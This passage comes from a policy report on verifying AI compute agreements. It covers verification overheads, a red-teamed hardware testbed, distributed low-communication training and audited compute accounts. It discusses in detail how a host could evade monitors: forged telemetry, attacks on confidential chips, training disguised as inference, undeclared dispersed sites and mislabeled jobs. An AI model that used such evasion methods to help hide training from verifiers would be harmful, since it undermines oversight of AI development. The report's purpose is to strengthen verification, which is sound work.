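| Proofs for 3,000 answers a day | 0.3% | Scaled up from a 13-billion-parameter model |
| 30 inspectors and 30 escorts at $130,000 a year | 0.8% | Assumed |
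| Slowdown from reproducible software | 0–15% | Recorded batch sizes (0%) or Detent (4–15%) |

Without the internal taps or any slowdown, the total is 2.0% to 2.4%. This is above the 1% target, mainly because of staff and downtime, which estimates of equipment cost leave out. With the internal taps and Detent, the total is about 6% to 19%, so whether the system stays below the 10% limit depends on the slowdown. The slowdown is the largest item, and a pilot that reported only the price of its equipment would omit it. A weekly 24-hour wipe would exceed the 10% limit by itself.

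The table also leaves out the audit room and the security clearances. The delay from clearances may matter more than their cost, since inspectors can't start until the host's government approves them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls for deploying the system within weeks or months, so a trial should record the wait for each approval.

Some of this overhead becomes a smaller share of the total as the fleet grows. For example, the 3,000 daily proofs need the same resources for a million chips as for 100,000. Wipes and slowdowns take the same percentage at any fleet size.

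Whether losing 10% of computing capacity is too much depends on the alternative. If governments had decided to stop training and could otherwise enforce this only by switching data centers off, a host would be better off with a system that reduced capacity by 30%. If the alternative were no agreement, a company might object to losing 1%. A fixed ceiling is a useful design target for engineers, but negotiators shouldn't reject a working system because it reduces capacity by 12%.

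### Who pays, and why a pilot looks easy

The host loses computing time, provides slower service and pays for escorts. The verifier normally pays its inspectors and could pay for the equipment it brings. In the OpenAI investigation, METR paid its own staff and OpenAI provided the computing. Governments would be the parties to a treaty, but companies own most of the data centers and would lose revenue under an agreement they had not signed. Governments could compensate these companies, and would need measured costs to set the amount.

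A host that wanted fewer inspections could exaggerate the losses they cause, and a verifier could demand extra wipes to slow a rival down. The parties should therefore calculate downtime from records that both can check, and agree on a maximum number of wipes and visits a year.

A trial with a willing host understates downtime, inspector effort and cost. The host can schedule the test for a quiet week, offer machines that no customer needs and assign its most helpful staff. OpenAI invited METR back twice and arranged interviews at short notice during a busy period. Even so, METR could not search OpenAI's systems directly or use the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR acknowledged that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators. A host under suspicion might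 use every procedural right it had, such as challenging an inspector's clearance or having lawyers review each document.

Trial organizers can measure some of that friction by staging it. In some rounds, they could tell the host's staff to cooperate only as much as the rules require. Inspectors would arrive without warning during peak demand and ask for records that take time to find. If a cooperative round takes 20 person-days and an uncooperative one takes 60, the treaty's budget should allow for 60. Organizers should also repeat both kinds of round, because a first visit includes delays that disappear once people know the procedure.

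## A red-teamed trial on sixteen chips

In most of the AI experiments so far, the people who built a detector also designed the attempts to evade it. Rahman and Tajdari, for example, did both in their tests of chip telemetry. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a trial that gives the two jobs to different organizations. Lucid will fit verification equipment to two servers in a government-funded research institute, and a red team under the institute's authority will try to defeat it. The project is to last 18 months.

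Each server holds eight Nvidia H100 chips and runs the institute's real work, so the trial can show how often ordinary jobs set off alarms. Tests with artificial workloads can't do this reliably. Lucid's announcement describes the design but includes no results and doesn't name the institute. In summer 2026 Amodo described the testbed as already operating, but Lucid describes the project as just starting and asks readers which claims to test.

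### Three claims and their evidence

| Claim | Main evidence | What the evidence can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | A cryptographic identity for each server, which auditors compare with its location | Chips that the host never declared |
| How the host uses them | A description of each job, compared with power and traffic readings | Forbidden work with similar readings |
| Which model is loaded | Signed statements from the processors and AI chips | Misuse of an approved model |

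The evidence for the first claim comes from a small control board that starts before the rest of the server. It checks the other components' built-in software for alterations, gives the server its identity, and signs the power readings. A host that controls a server's software can forge ordinary telemetry but can't change a signed reading without invalidating the signature. The signature doesn't show that the sensor measured correctly.

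For the second claim, a signed manifest describes each job. A programmable network card and a traffic shaper, which limits data rates, record how much data goes in and out. They also send users' requests to the chips at random. Another computer inside the cluster compares these readings with the manifest and issues a receipt. Each receipt contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so deleting or changing one would break the chain.

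The third claim relies on confidential computing, in which a chip isolates a program from the rest of the machine and signs a statement of what it has loaded. The H100, part of Nvidia's Hopper generation, supports this. According to Lawfare, confidential computing is probably enough to get verification started. That seems reasonable for a customer checking a cloud company. But such chips are vulnerable to physical attack, and under a treaty the host could open the machine and carry one out. The red team's findings here may be the most useful result of the trial.

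Lucid's system never copies or stores the full traffic. This protects the host's secrets, but the verifier can't rerun a sample of the work later. If a host passed off a forbidden job as a permitted one with similar power use and traffic, only the chips' signed statements could contradict the host's claim. Lucid also plans to develop recomputation and have red teams attack it in its partners' clusters.

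### Who builds and who attacks

Lucid builds and repairs the system. The institute alone writes the attack plan, and Lucid doesn't review it beforehand, so Lucid can't prepare for a particular attack or argue the team out of it. Lucid still knows the general kinds of attack, because its announcement lists them: tampering with the hardware, forging identities and power readings, sending traffic past the monitors, overloading them, and exploiting side channels.

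The company also has a commercial interest, which keeping the attack plan secret doesn't remove. Lucid is developing products for location checks and power readings, and two of the four acceptance targets concern those. A builder that helps set the targets has a reason to favor ones its products can meet. The institute should therefore be free to report any successful attack, even one outside all four targets.

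The institute runs the cluster for its users, so its red team may avoid attacks that would interrupt their work or damage an expensive server. A spare server for destructive tests would help.

Lucid and the institute are to agree on publication rules before testing begins, including rules for negative results. Lucid then can't hide a failure, but publication could still be slow. Security researchers normally give a manufacturer time to fix a flaw before they describe it, so a weakness in another company's chip might stay secret for months. Lucid also plans to publish the rules and attack methods at the end, so outsiders can't check until then whether anyone changed them. The institute could solve this by publishing commitments to both documents at the start.

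The red team's limited time and money are harder to fix. The 18 months have to cover construction and repairs as well as attacks, and the announcement gives no budget for the red team. Five people attacking for six months would put in 2.5 person-years of work. A state that assigned 100 people for three years would put in 300, or 120 times as much. Even Field Test 34, the American exercise with fake nuclear weapons, took 43 person-years. If a small team breaks the system, a state almost certainly could too, but a small team's failure is only weak evidence that a state would fail.

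### What passing each target would show

**Power.** Lucid's estimate of computing from power use must be within 10% of benchmark results for the H100. On sixteen chips, a host could hide the work of 1.6 chips within that margin. Averaging 100 independent readings would cut a typical random error from 10% to 1%, but it wouldn't correct an estimate that is always 10% too low for one kind of job. A host that wanted to cheat would choose that kind of job.

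Passing would therefore show that the estimate is accurate for standard, honest work, but not that it stays accurate under a work schedule like the one Kimpson, Baker and Graham designed to hide computation. A stronger target would limit the largest error the red team can produce with jobs of its own choosing.

**Moved chips.** The system must detect an unauthorized change in the chips' location. This is the only target that bears on undeclared compute, because detecting a move could reveal that chips are leaving the declared fleet for a secret site. The target has no stated distance, deadline or detection probability. If the team moved chips ten times and the system noticed every time, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. The team should test moving one chip separately from moving a whole server, because the identity belongs to the server. The trial should also count how many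 routine repairs raise an alarm, since technicians sometimes replace faulty parts.

**Excess traffic.** The system must detect network traffic above approved thresholds. Passing would show that the meter works and that the team found no way around it, but not that the threshold is low enough. If the threshold were 10 megabytes per second, for example, a server could send out the weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, in about 28 hours without exceeding it.

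**Serious flaws.** Lucid must fix every vulnerability rated high or critical that the tests uncover. A weaker red team makes this target easier to meet, and if the team found nothing, Lucid would meet it by default. The result is meaningful only alongside the number of flaws found and the effort spent looking for them.

The ratings suit ordinary computer security better than a treaty. Under version 3.1 of the standard scoring system, a flaw gets a lower score if the attacker needs physical access to the machine. A flaw that let such an attacker falsify all of a device's data, but do no other harm, would score 4.6 out of 10. That counts as medium, so Lucid could leave it unrepaired and still meet the target. In a treaty, the attacker is the host, who always has physical access, and the verifier's main fear is falsified readings. The institute should rate each flaw by whether it would let a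 host make a false claim.

### Criteria without a target

Lucid sets a target for only one of the six criteria for a trial, detection, and gives no number for it. It sets no limits for false alarms, time to result, leakage, burden or cost. The trial may still produce some of these figures, because Lucid intends to measure side channels and learn what it costs to make a combination of evidence withstand attack. But without limits set beforehand, Lucid could present almost any figure as acceptable.

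The most important omission is a limit on false alarms. Without one, a device that raised an alarm every minute would pass both detection targets, because it would detect every moved chip and every burst of excess traffic.

### How ready the parts are

Amodo has graded the engineering work behind AI 2040: Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for how the United States and China could verifiably slow AI development. The proposal relies on network taps and recomputation. *Fides*, an open-source software project built around the proposal, lists most of Amodo's grades, and Lucid Computing cites several more.

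| Component | Amodo's grade | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation algorithms | Active | Laboratory tests of methods such as DiFR |
| Memory wipes | Uncertain | Amodo's own measurements, with no adversarial test reported |
| New types of network tap | Not started | Designs on paper |
| Security of the recomputation servers | Not on track | Designs on paper |
| Protection against side channels | Not on track | Measurements of single channels, but no combined defense |
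| Assurance that taps are correctly installed | Not on track | Lucid plans documentation for its own devices |
| Red-teaming of recomputation | Not started | Lucid plans to do this |

The grades measure progress on the proposal's own tasks, so a low grade doesn't always mean the technology is missing. For example, Amodo grades a reproducible system for inference as not started, although DeepSeek already uses reproducible software.

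Still, the algorithms are clearly ahead of the equipment and the security around it. Cankaya and colleagues specified a tap in April 2026 but had not yet developed a demonstration device. The plan for combining taps with recomputation is at a similar stage, and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* invites critics to attack the design on paper before anyone attacks it in a laboratory. Memory wipes are further along, since samdorey reports working code and measured speeds. An outside team might have caught the mistake that Amodo had to correct in its first results.

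More software won't close this gap. Of the 17 tasks that Amodo graded, *Fides* treats six as purely physical, including installing taps and guarding the site. *Fides* passes all 108 of its own tests. In its demonstration, a simulated device slips one training step into each period of declared inference, and random checks have about a 46% chance per period of exposing it. The demonstration uses no real chip, so it confirms the cryptography and the sampling arithmetic but not how a working system behaves. *Fides* also includes attacks on its own copies of two recomputation methods, but its documentation doesn't present these as red-teaming of the real methods.

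Researchers could start some of the physical work at another Lucid site. Lucid Computing's *Lab Access Program* offers free use of a cabinet in a data center in Sunnyvale, California. The cabinet suits trials of power meters, network equipment and inspection routines. It has no high-speed training network and no guaranteed AI chips, so researchers can't use it to find out what sensors would record during large-scale training.

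Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the proposal's verification technology will take one to two years to get ready. The blog's author had recently recommended grants to organizations working on that technology. Lucid allows 18 months for a red-teamed pilot on sixteen chips, and says the result will not be "a treaty-grade verification stack". Two years for the whole system therefore looks optimistic, unless many teams work on different parts at once.

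### What to fix before testing starts

The claim has to come first, because the red team needs to know what counts as a successful attack. Lucid's example, "this cluster ran only inference during the reporting period", does not specify how much training would violate it. If the team fine-tunes a small model for ten minutes without raising an alarm, Lucid could reply that the claim was about serious training. The parties should define the shortest and smallest training run that counts as a violation.

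Each threshold should specify a detection rate, a time limit for detection and a false-alarm rate. For example, the target could be to detect at least 90% of chip movements within a day, with no more than one false alarm a month. To demonstrate that detection rate with 95% confidence, the system would have to catch 29 out of 29 independent movements. To demonstrate the false-alarm rate, it would have to run for about three months without a false alarm. A limit of one false alarm a year would take about three years to confirm on this pair of servers, twice the length of the project. The parties should calculate the testing time before they choose a limit, since some reasonable limits cannot be tested in the time available.

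The red team's budget should specify person-days, money, physical access and knowledge of the design. Since a state under a treaty would know the design, the team should have the full documentation from the first day. The team should record how long each successful attack took, because a system that is defeated after 200 person-days is better than one that is defeated after two, even though both would fail a pass-or-fail test.

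The trial also needs a stopping rule. A system that misses 10% of violations has only a 4% chance of catching every violation in a series of 30. If the builder could start again after every failed series and report the best of ten, that chance would rise to 35%. The parties should fix the number of series in advance and publish the results of all of them.

If 5 of 100 attacks succeed and Lucid repairs the cause of each, the repaired system has still not survived 100 attacks, because most of them were on an earlier version and Lucid now knows what they were. The institute should keep some attacks back for the final version and leave enough time to run them, or the project could end with a repaired system that nobody has tested.

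Finally, the agreement should name a publication date and let the institute publish without Lucid's approval. It should require a result for every planned attack, including any the team abandoned. Lucid's rule for the Sunnyvale site is looser. Researchers there must publish an account of their work, but the stated conditions don't stop them from deciding afterward which results to include.

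## Training spread across many sites with little communication

Lucid's red team will attack two servers at one institute, and Amodo's pilot covers one rack. Results from a single site are enough for a treaty only if a large training run has to take place at a single site. That constraint is weakening, because researchers have trained large models on chips in different cities and countries over ordinary internet connections.

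*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of training across many sites. In distributed training, one organization coordinates chips at several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, many contributors lend their chips and no central body is in charge. A treaty would mainly concern distributed training, since the suspected violator is a government or a large company, but most published measurements come from runs with outside contributors.

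### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In ordinary training, each group of chips trains a copy of the model on different data, and the groups average their gradients after every step so the copies stay identical. The gradients take up about as much space as the weights, and no group can start the next step until the exchange finishes.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that chips inside one server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and servers in the same data center exchange tens of gigabytes per second. An internet connection carries tens of megabytes per second, roughly a thousand times less than the connection between servers. For a model with billions of parameters, one exchange over a home connection would take tens of minutes, while a training step in a data center can take less than a second.

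DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, reduces how often the sites communicate. Each site trains its own copy of the model for *H* steps, then sends only the change in its weights. The sites apply the average change and start again from the same weights. According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), this cuts the number of exchanges by roughly a factor of *H*, but the average is less useful because the copies drift apart between exchanges.

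SparseLoCo, introduced in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), also makes each update smaller. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues used it to train a model with 72 billion parameters in *Covenant-72B* (2026). Out of every 4,096 changes, each participant sent only the 64 largest, at 14 bits each. This took 896 bits, 146 times less than the 131,072 needed to send all 4,096 at full precision. Each participant added most of what it had left out to its next update, so little information was permanently lost. Because participants exchanged updates only every 30 steps, total traffic was about 4,400 times less than if they had sent full gradients at every step.

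### The largest runs so far

| Run | Parameters | Participants | Reduction in traffic | Compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 | 8-bit updates, every 100 steps | Chips computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 at once, 16.9 on average | 146-fold compression, every 30 steps | Chips computing 94.5% of the time, similar test scores |
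| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12 billion | Four US regions | 236 times less bandwidth | Equal quality on standard tests |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 over 40 days | About 100-fold compression between parts of the model | 63% of the efficiency, slightly worse quality |

The figures for Decoupled DiLoCo, a Google method, come from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B.

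Covenant-72B is still the largest of these but small by frontier standards. Each participant had at least eight B200 chips, so a full round used 160 chips or somewhat more. The whole run took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, a twentieth of the EU's threshold.

The evidence is mixed on whether this kind of training lowers a model's quality. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama-2-70B, which had almost twice as much training data. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% against 84.3%. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and better data for Covenant-72B could have hidden a loss from the training method. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. Pluralis-8B was compared more directly, with a reference run in a data center, and stayed close to it throughout, but it is only about an eighth the size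 of Covenant-72B.

Covenant's published connection speeds also don't fit its other figures. Each compressed update was about 2 gigabytes, and every participant downloaded everyone else's, or about 38 gigabytes in a full round. That would take ten minutes at the stated limit of 500 megabits per second, but the reported exchange took 70 seconds. Perhaps the speeds were in megabytes per second, or much of the transfer happened while the chips were computing. A verifier who used the published speed to choose a limit could be wrong by a factor of eight, so a trial should count the bytes that cross the cable.

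### What a bandwidth cap would do

Suppose the parties set Scher and Thiergart's cap on data traffic at 10 megabytes per second for each rack. At two bytes per token, this allows 5 million tokens of text per second, which is ample for a chatbot but may be too little for a service that handles a lot of video.

Suppose a host tries to train a trillion-parameter model on many such racks, each with its own copy. Sending a full 8-bit update would take about 28 hours, the same as sending the weights. If the racks had to send one after every 10-second step, training would be about 10,000 times slower.

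Low-communication training removes most of that protection. At full precision the update is 4 terabytes, and Covenant's compression reduces it to about 27 gigabytes. Sending this takes about 46 minutes. If each step takes 10 seconds, the racks compute for 5 minutes between exchanges, so each round takes 51 minutes instead of 5. The slowdown is

1 + *U* / (*B* × *H* × *t*)

where *U* is the size of the compressed update, *B* is the cap, *H* is the number of steps between exchanges and *t* is the time per step.

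| Cap per rack | Time to send one update | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MB per second | 7.6 hours | 92 times |
| 10 MB per second | 46 minutes | 10 times |
| 100 MB per second | 4.6 minutes | 1.9 times |
| 1,000 MB per second | 27 seconds | 1.1 times |

The tenfold figure is a rough guide. It assumes that each rack can hold and train a full copy of the model, the racks stop computing during an exchange, and Covenant's compression works equally well on a model 14 times as large. It also counts only the time to send an update. If every rack had to download all the others' updates, as in Covenant, each exchange would take 44 days for a cluster of 100,000 chips in 1,389 racks. A central server could avoid this by averaging the updates and returning a single compressed result, though compressing the average might reduce quality.

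Adding copies also makes the average less useful. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulated training across many small sites and estimated that with two sites, computation was 80% as effective as in ordinary training, but with 625 sites it was only 15% as effective. If the 15% figure applied to the capped racks, the tenfold slowdown would become about 66-fold. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters.

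Other changes would make the cap less effective. With 40-second steps like Covenant's, the slowdown would be only 3.3-fold. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes how to do part of the exchange while the chips keep computing. With a cap of 100 megabytes per second, doing the whole exchange during computation could eliminate the delay. A smaller model also has smaller updates. With the same 10-second steps and a 10-megabyte cap, a model with 160 billion parameters would train only about 2.5 times more slowly, even without better compression.

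The worked example covers pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Later stages of training need less communication. In reinforcement learning, for instance, many chips can generate attempts at a task as text and send them to a smaller group that updates the model. Kryś and colleagues consider this later training particularly suitable for slow connections. A cap that slows pretraining tenfold might therefore do little to stop a host from improving a model it already has. Compartmentalization checks or regular memory erasure could partly address this problem.

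### What a pilot at one site would miss

Rules that apply only to large clusters can miss a training run spread across small ones. The strictest proposal Rahman examined would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. Rahman estimated what it would take to exceed several training thresholds using only sites below the registration limit, assuming up to two years of training over 100-megabit-per-second connections.

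| Operations, after losses from distribution | Sites | Hardware cost | Ordinary training that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (the proposed ban) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ (the EU's threshold) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Meta's Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ (a threshold in California law) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

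The last column is lower for the larger runs because small sites lack the memory for large models, so they have to train a smaller model far more than is efficient. Crossing a legal threshold is therefore easier than producing the kind of model the threshold was meant to catch. In the simulation, $3.8 billion of hardware trained a model about as good as one from an ordinary run with a fifth as many operations. Rahman thinks this measure underrates models trained moderately more than is efficient, but the largest runs used 26 to 51 times the efficient amount of training.

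Splitting a training run across sites also weakens the signal at each building's power meter. Parshall recorded a swing of 150 watts per chip, so sixteen chips would produce a swing of 2.4 kilowatts, compared with 15 megawatts for 100,000 chips. The building detector that Kimpson and colleagues simulated would probably not flag the smaller swing, because its examples of honest work included eight small training jobs running in the background.

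Spreading training across sites affects sensors on individual chips less, because each site still performs the usual training steps between exchanges. But the verifier needs access to the site, and what it finds there may look permissible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that classifiers become less accurate when training is spread across several cloud providers. In the Pluralis-8B run, most participants held only one of seven parts of the model, so an inspector at one of those sites would have found nothing to show how large the whole run was.

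Undeclared sites are the greatest difficulty. The verifier can limit a declared rack's traffic with its own equipment, but it can't do that at a warehouse it doesn't know about. Limiting everyone's internet speed instead would be hugely unpopular, and Rahman rejects the idea. The simulated sites needed less than 40 megabits per second to pass 10²⁵ operations, while the average American connection downloads at 310 and uploads at 57. Internet companies couldn't read the encrypted traffic, and its volume alone would not look unusual.

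### What spreading out costs the host

These methods reduce communication but not the amount of computing that training requires, so Kryś and colleagues expect chips, and export controls on them, to remain important. In Rahman's simulation, a distributed run of 10²⁵ operations cost about three times as much as a centralized one. The 34 sites would need 544 advanced chips, and the 4,706 sites would need about 75,000. A registry that tracked most of the world's AI chips would make it hard to obtain that many unnoticed.

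Each extra site also gives the verifier another chance to discover the run. If each site independently has a 1% chance of being exposed during the run, perhaps by an employee, supplier or landlord, the chance that at least one is exposed is 29% with 34 sites and 99.8% with 625. A company would find it hard to recruit technicians for hundreds of sites without telling any of them enough to become a whistleblower.

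A government has more ways than a private group to keep such a program secret. It can use military sites, classify the purchases and punish anyone who talks. Rahman rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programs as high against private groups but low against states. Chip registries with location checks and short-notice inspections receive a medium rating against states. Finding one site might not be enough, since some newer methods let training continue when sites drop out, and the Pluralis-8B run survived 607 departures. Inspectors would need to visit the suspected sites at the same time and show that the sites were working together.

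Rahman's main proposal is to require registration of clusters with a lot of memory, even if their computing power is below the limit. A threshold of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, would raise the cost of a hidden 10²⁵-operation run by about half. The host would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, which would also make exposure more likely. Ordinary research workstations would remain exempt. If a memory limit were not enough, *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests lowering the maximum size of unmonitored clusters, though this would make chip tracking harder and more intrusive. Scher and Thiergart also warn that governments may have to monitor fairly small data centers, such as those with about 5,000 chips.

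### Measuring the slowdown, with an expiry date

A pilot can measure how much a bandwidth cap slows training, but it can't show that the cap prevents training, because training remains possible at almost any bandwidth. The organizers could give a red team the best published low-communication methods and ask it to train a model to a set quality on capped racks. They would then compare the time and chip-hours with those of an ordinary run on the same racks without the cap, and repeat the test at several caps.

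A trial needs to test several bandwidth caps because, in Rahman's simulation, most of the protection appeared only at the lowest speeds. The hardware for a run of 10²⁵ operations cost $13 million with connections of 1,000 megabits per second, $31 million with 100, $119 million with 30, and $2.8 billion with 10. Evaluators who tested only 100 and 1,000 megabits might conclude that caps hardly matter, or, if they tested only 10, that caps nearly always work. The cap in the worked example, 10 megabytes per second, is 80 megabits per second, close to the speed at which Rahman found that distribution was no great obstacle.

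The trial should also vary the model size and the number of copies, and run each test long enough for errors to build up. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated exchanges over long-distance fiber using a tiny model with 22,000 parameters. When updates were compressed to 4 bits per value, the model's error was 1.8% higher than with a perfect connection after 40 exchanges, but 86% higher after 640. A small change to how the central server applied the updates then eliminated the extra error. A short trial would have missed the growth in error, and a trial that ended before someone found the remedy would have overstated the protection.

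The ordinary run needs as much tuning as the capped one. In another of Reddy's tests, compressing updates to 1 bit per value seemed to improve a language model slightly, but only because the compression happened to reduce the magnitude of each update. The same reduction helped just as much with a perfect connection. Without that check, evaluators could conclude that a cap doesn't harm the host's training when the comparison run was poorly tuned.

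Even a careful measurement will go out of date as compression improves. Rahman's simulator assumed 16-fold compression until the Covenant-72B training run, after which Rahman raised the figure to 150-fold. In the worked example with a cap of 10 megabytes per second, training slows by a factor of 84 with 16-fold compression, but only by a factor of 10 with Covenant's. If a treaty had relied on the 84-fold slowdown, one published training run would have removed most of the protection, even though the verifier's equipment still worked.

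Each result should therefore have an expiry date. Suppose a trial measures a slowdown of *s*, the treaty needs at least *m*, and the traffic that training requires halves every *y* months. If the racks stop computing during exchanges, the result remains good enough for

*y* × log₂((*s* − 1) / (*m* − 1)) months

If the measured slowdown is 10, the required slowdown is 5 and traffic halves every year, the result expires after 14 months. If traffic halves every six months, it expires after seven. Nobody knows the true rate, and progress may come in jumps, so the parties should also retest whenever someone publishes a substantially better method. Retesting would be much quicker if they kept the test racks, the data and the ordinary run from the first trial.

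The expiry date should apply to the cap as well as the report. If the parties can't complete a new test in time, the treaty could lower the cap automatically until they do. This would give the host a reason to cooperate with the retest, since a lower cap would restrict its legitimate services. The trial should measure how far the cap can fall before those services suffer, because below that point the verifier would need another way to rule out training.

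## From a small pilot to a company's whole fleet

Power sensors, memory wipes and bandwidth caps cover only the racks where they are used. A company's promise to use less of its computing to build better AI applies to all its chips, including rented ones. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, published two proposals for checking such promises through company-wide accounts.

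### An account of every chip-hour

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing among AI research, safety research and customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that almost any plan to slow AI development needs these audited reports unless it switches the chips off, because a company could follow the rules on monitored chips and break them on others. Even rules that don't limit computing need such audits. For example, if a company had to wait several months before using a new model in its own research, auditors would have to confirm that none of its internal jobs was running that model.

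*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how the accounts would work. The company would log every job with its chip-hours, chip type, time, and the person or customer responsible. For research, the log would also record the code, the data, and any AI agent that started the job. For inference, it would record the model, the number of tokens, and whether the output is later used in training.

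The company then converts the chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips that would do the same work). AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it makes the models any more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Their two example reports show a company before and after it moves computing away from capabilities work.

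| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together are the company's capabilities work, which falls from 66% to 20%.

The company could publish such a report every two weeks, with an estimate of its error rate and short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that are not capabilities work. A third-party auditor would verify the report. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false statements are punished. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks companies file under California's SB 53 and moving later to financial reports.

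Anthropic's filing to go public already gives investors a rough version of such a log by breaking down its $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026. Most of the money went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. But a bill in dollars can't replace a log in chip-hours, because the price of a chip-hour differs between contracts.

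### Checking the labels and finding the gaps

As with declared chips, auditors have to check both that the reported work is labeled correctly and that nothing is missing.

Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities work is hard to define precisely. An earlier proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested a way around this. A company would have to use, for example, at least 70% of its computing for customers and 25% for safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results of that research. It could still slip capabilities research into the 25%, but it would pay for all of that research and share the benefit with its rivals. But a company might keep its best code out of its safety experiments, which would make them less useful.

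The 30 project descriptions offer some protection against false labels. In the second example, other research takes 11% of the company's computing. Suppose one of those 11 percentage points is really capabilities work. If auditors choose projects in proportion to their computing, each project they choose has a 1 in 11 chance of being mislabeled, and a sample of 30 has a 94% chance of including at least one. But if a reader would recognize only one mislabeled project in ten from the company's own description, the chance of exposing the lie falls to 24%. The sample would also miss capabilities work disguised as customer inference, because it covers only research projects.

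AI reviewers could read the code behind far more jobs. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR used AI to work through about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments from the Hugging Face incident. The computing cost METR $400,000, or about $300 per transcript. At that price, reviewing 10,000 jobs every two weeks would cost about $80 million a year, less than half a percent of what Anthropic spends on computing.

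Reliability is the harder problem, because METR could not be sure its AI reviewers were describing the evidence correctly. Auditors who enforce a cap would also need AI reviewers from someone other than the host, whereas METR used OpenAI's own models. A trial should plant mislabeled jobs in the log and count how many the reviewers find.

Some customers' contracts forbid the company from keeping their prompts and answers, so auditors can't read a transcript or rerun the work. A dishonest company could hide training by labeling it as inference for these customers. Power or traffic readings could still expose it, which is a reason to combine the accounts with physical sensors.

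Auditors can look for missing computing by comparing the log with records from outside the company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which estimates how much computing five leading developers use, notes that some of them mainly rent it, so cloud suppliers' bills can provide a second count. If suppliers charged a company for a million H100-equivalents and its log covers 940,000, the company has to explain the other 60,000. The bills won't help if a friendly firm uses its own chips to run experiments for the company. Dean and Larsen say they worry most about two attacks, outside computing and false labels.

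### What an error of 6% would allow

Dean and Larsen don't consider their basic audit strong enough to verify a slowdown, because a real cap would give companies a powerful reason to cheat. They argue that additional measures could "limit error to ~6%, even under significant adversarial pressure".

This 6% figure is a forecast for a stronger audit that no company has yet undergone, and it is based on arguments about possible attacks, not on a trial. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail". They also do not specify in their summary of the estimate what the 6% is a share of. It is presumably the company's total computing, since that is what the reports divide up.

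In a fleet equal to a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, or 4 × 10¹⁴ at 40% utilization. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so the hidden chips could perform

60,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations

That is nearly double California's legal threshold and 19 times the EU's. The table shows how small the error would have to be to rule out various runs on such a fleet.

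| Size of hidden run | Chips needed for 90 days | Share of a million-chip fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations (the strictest proposed ban in Rahman's simulation) | 320 | 0.03% |
| 10²⁵ (EU threshold) | 3,200 | 0.3% |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1-405B, from 2024) | 12,200 | 1.2% |
| 10²⁶ (California threshold) | 32,000 | 3.2% |

The hidden run would take about 390 times as many operations as Covenant-72B, the largest of the low-communication runs. The company could openly put 20% of its fleet into one 90-day run, which would take about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly three times as many as the hidden run.

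Another possible reading is that auditors could misjudge capabilities work by 6% of its own size. Under a 15% cap, that error would be 0.9% of the fleet, or 9,000 chips. Those chips could still perform 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, nearly three times the EU threshold.

A company could also use the hidden chips for something other than one large training run. When the EU drafted its law, the first stage of training used 90% to 99% of a model's training computation, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also improve models through later training and with data that other models generate. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) list fine-tuning and the reuse of existing models among the loopholes in legal thresholds. To close these loopholes, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the computing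 a developer uses for a project.

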